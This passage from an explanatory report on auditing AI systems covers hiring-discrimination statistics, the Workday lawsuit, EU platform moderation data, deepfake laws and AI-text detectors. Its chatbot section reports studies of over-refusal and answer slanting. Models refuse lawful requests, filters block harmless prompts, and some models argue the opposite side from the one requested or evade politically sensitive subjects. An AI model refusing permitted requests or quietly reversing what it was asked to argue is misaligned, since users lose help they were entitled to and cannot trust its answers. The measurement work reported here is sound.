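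The results were less reliable when applicants with poor finances complained most. At a threshold of 1.6, a faster but less rigorous version of the test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 1.05 times the overall risk, so a flag is only a signal of possible discrimination.

### False alarms among 800 groups

Testing many groups produces many false alarms. If an auditor tests 800 subgroups at the 5% level and the system treats everyone equally, about 40 of them will by chance seem to suffer discrimination.

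The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 800 groups, a result then raises an alarm only if it would occur by chance at most 0.00625% of the time, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict: it allows some false alarms but aims to keep their average share of all alarms below a chosen level, such as 5%.

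Both corrections cause auditors to miss more real discrimination. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of people in each of 40 groups and 5% in each of the other 760. The auditor has 430 decisions for each group and compares them with an equally large sample of other people, whose error rate is 5%. If the tests are independent, the average results would be roughly as follows.

| Method | Harmed groups found, out of 40 | False alarms |
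|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32 | 38 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 11 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5 | 0.05 |

The auditor would need about 1,290 decisions per group, three times as many, to find 32 of the harmed groups with the Bonferroni correction. Alternatively, the auditor could use new decisions to retest only the 70 groups that raised alarms without the correction. A second test of the same size as the first, at the 5% level, would confirm about 26 harmed groups and leave about two false alarms. But the system might keep harming people while the auditor collected the new data.

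The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing reduced the share of pymetrics positions that failed the four-fifths rule from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues used the corrected figures for their main findings, but noted that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

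Continuous monitoring can also cause false alarms, because checking the data after every complaint gives many chances to be misled. The test that Dai and colleagues prefer avoids this by treating the evidence like winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the agency wants an alarm if widows with a foreign pension submit more than 1% of complaints, which is twice their share of claimants. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1, increases it by 99% whenever such a widow complains, and reduces it by 1% whenever anyone else does. If the widows submit exactly 1% of complaints, the stake stays at $1 on average, so it is unlikely to grow large.

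For a single group, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches $20, which happens by chance at most 5% of the time, however often the agency checks. For 800 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to $16,000. If the widows really submit 7.5% of complaints, the agency would need about 230 complaints to reach this threshold, compared with about 70 when testing only the widows. Dai and colleagues found that the correction caused only a relatively minor delay in their vaccine data, which had far fewer groups.

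### Missing data on ethnicity and disability

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. About 60% of pymetrics applicants had no race on record, partly because some employers did not let the company ask. The researchers required at least 30 applicants with a recorded race for each position, so they could test for discrimination against Black applicants at only 772 of 1,746 positions. Their summary of applicants covered sex, race and country but not disability.

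Missing answers can also distort the rates. Suppose 40% of Black applicants state their race, and the software selects 55% of them but 40% of the Black applicants who leave the question blank. It selects 60% of white applicants whether they answer or not. An auditor who uses only the recorded answers will calculate an impact ratio of 0.92, but the true ratio is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

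Researchers sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses. This can help with large groups, but it misclassifies many individuals, and surnames don't indicate disability. An organization could instead confidentially survey a random sample of applicants and store the answers separately from the files recruiters see.

European data protection law generally prohibits organizations from processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or religion unless a specific exception applies. The AI Act originally created an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems, but the use must still be strictly necessary. An organization must first consider whether other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive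 data, avoid sharing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so organizations can usually check for differences between men and women without the exception. The exception also does not require anyone to reveal their ethnicity or disability. People who fear discrimination have good reason to leave the question blank, especially after a government used nationality to select people for fraud checks.

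### Whether unequal outcomes are enough

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm. A hiring model that fails the four-fifths test is therefore not necessarily illegal.

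In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to the order, disparate-impact theory wrongly presumes discrimination from unequal outcomes even when everyone has had an equal opportunity to succeed, and it pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. An executive order cannot repeal the employment statute, so people can still sue. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's longer-term effect on US policy unclear.

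The order has a point about causes, because groups can differ in experience or qualifications, and a disparity alone does not show whether the employer's test is a good one. But the legal defense exists for this reason, and a rule that required proof of intent would miss many harms from software. The American health score put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones without using race and without anyone needing to intend discrimination. European law keeps a rule similar to disparate impact, which prohibits indirect discrimination unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

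### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing these rules on a company whose software many employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that used Workday's hiring tools rejected him more than 100 times. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the claim of disparate impact to proceed but rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. Dunham reports that the judge also ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

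In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, and that employers make the decisions. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

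Mobley's rejections cannot settle whether Workday's software was biased. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with a 3% chance of an offer on each application would have about a 5% chance of 100 rejections in a row. Some of Mobley's rejections came within hours, which suggests that software was involved but not that it was biased.

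One of Workday's counterarguments is also weak. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would include successful applicants and measure each age group's rejection rate for similar jobs with the feature on and off.

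The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday had to hand over do not include it. Graduation years on résumés could roughly indicate age, but many older applicants leave them out.

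## Restrictions of speech in moderation records and refusal tests

AI restricts lawful speech in three ways. Social media platforms use software to remove posts or show them to fewer people, and users may not notice when their posts are shown to fewer people. Chatbots refuse lawful requests or slant their answers. Laws against AI-generated fakes can also lead companies to delete legal material to avoid a penalty.

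### What the Digital Services Act reveals

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. Platforms also submit these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), each submission follows a form with 35 fields, including the ground for the decision and one of 17 broad categories. The law calls for statements to be as precise as reasonably possible but sets no benchmark for precision. Most submissions cite only a violation of the platform's terms.

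The database has to exclude personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, and it does not contain the posts themselves. A statement might record that a platform removed a post for hate speech on May 3, but a researcher cannot judge whether the platform was right without reading the post.

Every published statement also indicates whether the decision was automated, but platforms have filled in this field inconsistently. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database. Anyone relying on the database alone would have concluded that people took part in every decision on either platform.

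The database is large enough to study trends, but they can be hard to interpret. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.58 billion moderation actions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported over eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They found no significant change in the platforms' reported practices around the elections, even though TikTok, for example, had described new automatic measures for them. The platforms may have changed very little, or the reporting form may not have captured the changes. If a company trained new software to catch false voting instructions but filed the removals under the same broad category as before, the change would be hard to see.

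Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request more detailed, unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. This data could include removed posts, which researchers would need in order to check whether the removals were justified.

### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Users can appeal to the platform itself. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the DSA. The error rate across all moderation decisions may differ, because users appeal only a small share of them. At the pace Tessa and colleagues recorded, the eight largest platforms alone would make about 4.7 billion decisions in two years, nearly 30 times the number of appeals.

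Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 8,000. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, nobody has reviewed the other 980,000 removals. If all of those were justified, the wrongful share is 8,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.8%. If none were, it is 988,000 out of 1,000,000, or 98.8%. In general,

reversed ÷ removed ≤ wrongful share ≤ (reversed + not appealed) ÷ removed

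Neither extreme is likely, but the reversal rate of 40% is not a good estimate of the true share. People may be more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong, which would make the true share lower than 40%. But many people won't bother to appeal over a short comment, while a spammer who earns money from posts may appeal every removal. The reversal rate can also change even if the quality of moderation stays the same. If the platform made its appeal button easier to find, more people with weak cases might appeal, and the rate would fall.

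A random sample of removals would largely settle the question. If independent reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen posts from the million and found that the platform had wrongly removed 50, the wrongful share would be about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8% to 6.5%. The platform could let them read the posts at a secure site instead of publishing them.

The reviewers would also need a standard for what counts as a wrongful removal. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. Suppose that of the 1,000 sampled posts, 70 were illegal, 880 were lawful but broke the platform's rules, and 50 were lawful and broke no rules. The platform would have made a mistake under its own rules in 5% of cases but removed lawful expression in 93%. Much of that lawful expression would be spam,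 which few people want to protect, so counting every lawful post as a wrongful removal would make spam filtering appear to be the main threat to free speech.

The sample also does not show how likely the platform is to remove a post that follows its rules. If the million removals included 50,000 mistakes and users had written 500 million posts that followed the rules, the platform would have wrongly removed 0.01% of them. To find abusive posts that the platform should have removed, reviewers would need to sample the posts that stayed up.

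### Outside dispute bodies

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. Users pay little or nothing because platforms cover most of the cost. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of which the centre could accept. The centre checks whether the platform followed its own policies and does not decide whether a post is legal.

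In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred the nipples to comply with the rules. The Appeals Centre disagreed with the removal, and Facebook restored the photo about three months after the complaint. The Appeals Centre reviewed nearly 600 removed posts and disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases.

Platforms often did not provide the disputed content, and the Appeals Centre then usually decided in the user's favor by default. These default decisions made up 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review, and counting default decisions as disagreements would raise this to 88%. This problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 disputes about them fell within the Appeals Centre's remit, but it had received the content and decided the case in fewer than 150, and it disagreed with the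 platform in about a third of those.

The same problem affects a higher figure from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. But in cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favored the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable.

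They also report that platforms differ greatly in how often they follow User Rights' recommendations. By their broadest measure, the final result matched the recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. A user can win a dispute and still not get the post back. The European Commission has issued preliminary findings about platforms' appeal systems, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

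### Errors across languages and dialects

An average error rate can hide a filter's mistakes in a particular language, just as it hid the mistakes affecting widows in the benefits example. The consulting firm BSR reviewed Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021 and reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly restricted more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, while leaving up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Error rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets.

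The DSA requires the largest platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language, but companies can choose different indicators. A company that counted every removal without a successful appeal as correct would report an error rate of 0.8% in the earlier example, and its reported rate would be lowest in languages whose speakers seldom appeal. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a random sample of removals in each language.

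### Needless refusals by chatbots

Researchers can measure a chatbot's refusals without access to company records by sending it lawful requests. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, did this for eight models in August and September 2025. They sent each model the same 64 English prompts on controversial subjects, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory or whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

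| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Same company in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
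| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The American and French models explained every position, but all of them except Grok 4 were less willing to write a post promoting one. That difference is more informative than the models' ranking. GPT-5 accepted 51 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 47, a gap that a few different topics could have reversed. The researchers chose the topics and sent each prompt only once. They had also expanded the set of prompts since 2024, so the improvement may not be exactly as large as it appears in the table.

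The refusal rate depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models repeatedly between July and September 2025. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, compared with the 20% that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found. Neither figure measures how often the model refuses lawful requests in ordinary use. A provider could estimate this rate by having reviewers read a random sample of real refusals, with the same privacy safeguards as for other sensitive conversations.

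Newer models also do much better on some tests than on others. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared recent models from several companies. On XSTest, an older set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the models consistently refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, the rates were 15.2% to 45.2%. Developers may have fixed the kinds of mistakes that older tests check for without fixing others.

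Separate filters, as well as the model, can refuse requests. One filter may block a request before the model finishes answering, and another may block the finished answer. On one difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would therefore address only about a quarter of those refusals.

Some refusals concern requests whose legality or merit is disputed. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of various models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but declined to help. Pattison and Manuali consider this a failure of moral reasoning. A developer could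 reply that a chatbot cannot check whether a user has described a rule fairly, and that breaking an unjust law may still be a crime. The 75.4% figure therefore does not measure how often models refuse lawful speech.

### Slanted answers and state censorship

A chatbot can also restrict speech without refusing a request. For a chapter in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested whether models argue for whichever side a user requests. They drew 50 headlines at random from 30 American news sources, including left-wing and right-wing ones, and had models turn them into 264 questions. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to argue for "yes" and for "no" on each question, both in a direct answer and in a social media post.

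None of the four models refused, so a study that counted only refusals would have given them all perfect scores. But when the researchers asked for a post arguing "no," GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time, Grok 6%, and Gemini 3%. When they asked for "yes," GPT-4o argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

GPT-4o also judged which side each post took, and was 89% accurate when checked against human judgments. Some of the apparent reversals are therefore probably judging errors, but such errors would not easily explain why the reversal rate for "no" posts was about seven times as high for GPT-4o and DeepSeek as for Gemini. The results by topic are much less certain. GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts that were supposed to argue against free speech principles, but five questions are too few to establish a general bias.

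A reversal can also have causes other than political bias. A model may have learned to favor the more common or better-supported side of an argument, which may be what users want on a factual question. To test for political bias, an auditor could send matched requests that differ only in the politician or party named, just as hiring auditors send matched résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

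State censorship is easiest to recognize in Chinese models. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values," and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that only DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused to give arguments for a position. All the refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan.

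*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests that were identical except for which country they criticized and how likely the resulting text was to mobilize people. A reference to China raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points for Chinese models and by 23 points for American ones. The Chinese models seemed able to distinguish criticism from a call to protest. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labeled 95.2% of the mild political criticism as unlikely to mobilize anyone.

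The Chinese models censored less openly in Chinese than in English. They deflected the question or gave only qualified help in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A regulator that tested them only in English, or counted only outright refusals, would miss much of this. Even when a model's evasions suit a government, the government may not have ordered them, because models can also learn to avoid a subject from training data that censors have already filtered. The American models may have learned some of their caution about China this way.

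Two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages and found that these two refused especially often in Russian. The study counted some answers as refusals because the model said it did not know the person. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the information or was avoiding the question.

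### Court challenges to deepfake laws

The Washington Times (2026), citing the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that more than half of US states have passed laws against AI-generated fakes in elections. Courts have struck down several of them. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in California considered AB 2839, a state law against realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election. The law allowed anyone who received such a fake to sue, and it exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer.

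The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but held that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and because it was not the least restrictive means of protecting elections. The law also went further than defamation or fraud law, since it applied even if no one had suffered an injury.

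The same judge had already struck down AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that he based that decision on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed. In January 2026 another federal judge held Hawaii's election deepfake law unconstitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

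Minnesota's election deepfake law remains in force, but for reasons that have little to do with whether it is constitutional. In February 2026, an appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge in a separate case brought by X ruled that Section 230 does not override the law, without addressing the First Amendment.

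In May 2026, Minnesota lawmakers also voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that create nude images of real people, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, sued five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to suspend it, reasoning in part that a company that feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Techdirt, 2026) argues that xAI still has a good case because the law is badly drafted.

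These cases provide little evidence of how many lawful posts such laws would suppress. Judges can strike down a law because of its wording, before it causes any wrongful deletions. The judge in California first suspended AB 2839 in October 2024, within weeks of its passage, so there was little time to collect data.

### The 48-hour takedown duty

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

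Supporters emphasize fast removal because an image can spread widely within hours. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that AI has made it possible to target anyone, including children (FTC, 2026). Slow, careful review protects people who post lawful images, but it leaves victims' images online for longer.

Critics worry that the law encourages platforms to remove reported images without checking whether they are lawful. According to the National Law Review, a platform that removes an image after a report is protected even if the image turns out to be lawful. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a reported image violates the Act. If it leaves the image up, its expected penalty is 1% of $53,088, or about $530. If it removes the image, it risks no penalty. Few platforms would value an ordinary user's post at $530, and investigating the report would also cost money. The actual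 expected penalty is smaller because the FTC will not pursue every violation, but the incentive still favors removal.

Techdirt's *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act* warns that officials could use the law against satire. It quotes Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Some people took this as a reference to an AI-generated video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet.

Enforcement is too recent to show whether either side is right about the balance. The Act does not create a public database of removals or an appeals process for users, so outsiders may not find out. The FTC could ask platforms for a random sample of removed images and measure the share that were lawful. It could also sample rejected requests to see how often platforms failed victims. If platforms start using detectors to identify fakes, they may delete human work as well, because detectors sometimes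 mislabel it.

### Whose freedom of speech

People who want to protect free speech disagree about whose speech is at stake. Some see moderation as the platform's own expression, like a newspaper's choice of which letters to print. They think a law that forces a platform to restore a post threatens free speech more than the original removal did. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate content. It returned both cases to lower courts for technical reasons, but its opinion supported the idea that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in its feed. The Florida case was still heading for trial in June 2026, according to Techdirt.

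Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to speak and to receive information. A government may restrict that right only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The Convention binds governments, but the DSA also requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied a similar test from international law to AI companies' rules on disinformation. Seven of the eight companies had such rules, but none of the seven both defined disinformation and specified the harm they wanted to prevent.

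The Trump administration has accused both European regulators and AI companies of censorship. In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that tells federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy for the wider market, under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers its models toward ideological goals. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that this would cover only what companies claim about their chatbots, so a company could openly sell a "woke" one. The campaign group Free Press, in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech the administration dislikes.

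Others argue that platforms silence people by removing too little. A person who receives racist abuse after every post may stop posting, so deleting the abuse could protect more speech than it restricts. The Appeals Centre reviewed 1,433 cases in which platforms had left up content that users had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platforms in 70% of them. Euronews (2026) took this as evidence of systematic failure, but people and organizations had chosen which posts to dispute, so the 70%, like the reversal rate for removals, is not a reliable estimate of the overall error rate. It also does not measure how many people stopped posting because of abuse. Researchers could investigate that by measuring how people's posting frequency changes after they receive abuse and comparing it with the change among similar users who received none.

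### Oversight without censorship

A regulator that could order a platform to restore or delete particular lawful posts would be deciding what people may say. It could avoid this by regulating how platforms measure their moderation errors. For example, it could require each platform to draw random samples of removed and remaining posts in every major language, pay independent reviewers to judge them against the platform's published rules, and report the results. The regulator would check that the samples were random and the reviewers were independent, but would not overrule the reviewers' judgments.

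The reviewers would sometimes disagree, especially about satire and hate speech. Two panels with different political views could judge the same posts separately, and the platform could publish both error rates. If one panel found mistakes in 4% of removals and the other in 9%, readers would learn how much of the dispute depends on the reviewers' values.

National regulators certify the outside dispute bodies, but the bodies make their own decisions, so the government is already somewhat removed from rulings on individual posts. Users and platforms can still go to court. However, platforms pay fees for the cases and users choose where to complain, so a dispute body may attract more business if it often sides with users. A regulator could check for this bias by giving the same sample of cases to several bodies and comparing their decisions.

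A regulator could publish how chatbots respond to matched requests without declaring any answer correct. It could still bias the results by choosing the questions, so it would be better to draw them at random from a wide range of news sources, as Greene and Shapiro did. Under the FTC's proposal, by contrast, officials might have to decide which hidden objectives count as ideological, and every administration would be tempted to apply that label to its opponents' views.

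A duty to publish moderation figures can raise free speech problems in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to report numerical error rates under the platform's own definitions might be more likely to survive a challenge, but courts have not settled this. The duty would also need a penalty, since platforms can ignore recommendations. Meta, for example, has mostly ignored those of User Rights. The regulator could fine a company for failing to draw a proper sample, regardless of what the sampled posts said.

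## Measuring AI-generated inauthentic content

Inauthentic content is harder for moderators to recognize than threats or nudity, which they can often identify from the post itself. Suppose a language model writes a polite comment opposing a new bus lane. A resident who posts it under her own name and says that AI helped her deceives nobody. But if a parking company posts a hundred versions, each under the name of a different invented resident, the council will think that a hundred people object. Nobody reading just one of these comments could tell that the resident is invented or that the company posted the others.

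Providers also have trouble identifying abuse from individual user requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a gray zone of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Sexual images of real people are the main exception, because a single image can do serious harm.

Researchers look for AI-generated content using statistical detectors and hidden marks in files. They study networks of accounts and AI companies' published reports on misuse to find out who is behind the content.

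### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A statistical detector uses a text's wording to estimate whether AI wrote it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to language models, since AI writing tends to be more predictable. Both kinds make mistakes, so the share of texts a detector flags differs from the share that AI wrote.

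A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged texts include both correct and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

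Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 14% of the 10,000 reviews on a website as AI-generated. The true share of AI-generated reviews is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 10.6%. AI therefore wrote about 1,060 of the reviews, and the detector flags about 950 of them. It also flags about 450 of the 8,940 human reviews, so people wrote about a third of the flagged reviews.

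The result depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and the flagged share at 14%.

| Specificity | True share of AI texts | Human work among flagged texts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13.6% | 12% |
| 95% | 10.6% | 32% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 68% |
| 86% | 0% | 100% |

A detector's false positive rate, measured on one kind of text, may not hold for another. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector called open Pangram to flag only 1% of the human texts in a standard test set. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online. It flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them.

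These differences can greatly change a comparison. Suppose the detector flags 35% of pages in both groups and catches 72.5% of AI texts, roughly its sensitivity on English test sets. By the formula, the true share of AI texts is about 45% for the English pages and 15% for the mixed-language ones.

Sensitivity varies just as much. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI texts in a test set of other languages. Binoculars caught 73% of the AI texts in one English test set, but *Gen-Review* (2025) found that it caught all of the peer reviews the researchers had generated themselves. *Gen-Review* still advises caution because the detector could lead to false accusations.

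Researchers can measure a detector's false alarms on texts that predate AI writing tools, but they rarely have a similar way to count the AI texts it misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very few false alarms under strict settings. With looser settings that also counted "mixed" texts as AI, one detector's false alarm rate rose about tenfold. The researchers could not estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI.

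The correction also works only for totals. It can show that about 450 of the 1,400 flagged reviews were written by humans, but not which ones. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector's score is not enough to determine whether that is true.

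### AI text on the web and social media

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dated between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English, and let the error rates vary with language, page length and type of website.

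An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
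| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most central websites | 11.6% |
| Least central websites | 27.5% |

The narrow interval depends on the model's assumptions. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered. The two detectors also tended to miss the same AI texts, which makes the model underestimate the total.

Links between websites suggest that the average reader encounters less AI text than its one-quarter share of pages implies, though links are only a rough guide to visits. The researchers ranked websites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many important sites link to it. AI text is least common on the most central sites, which had 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the PageRank over the whole period.

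The study also does not measure deception. It counts a roofer's price list that a chatbot tidied up the same as a fake news site. To measure inauthentic content, researchers would have to take a random sample of the AI pages and check who published each page and what it claims to be.

Studies of other kinds of text have produced very different figures. Visokay and colleagues report that an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025 found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. They also cite research by the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of all pages could still be rising. For example, if AI writes half of new pages and a fifth of existing ones, its overall share will keep growing even if its share of new pages stays the same.

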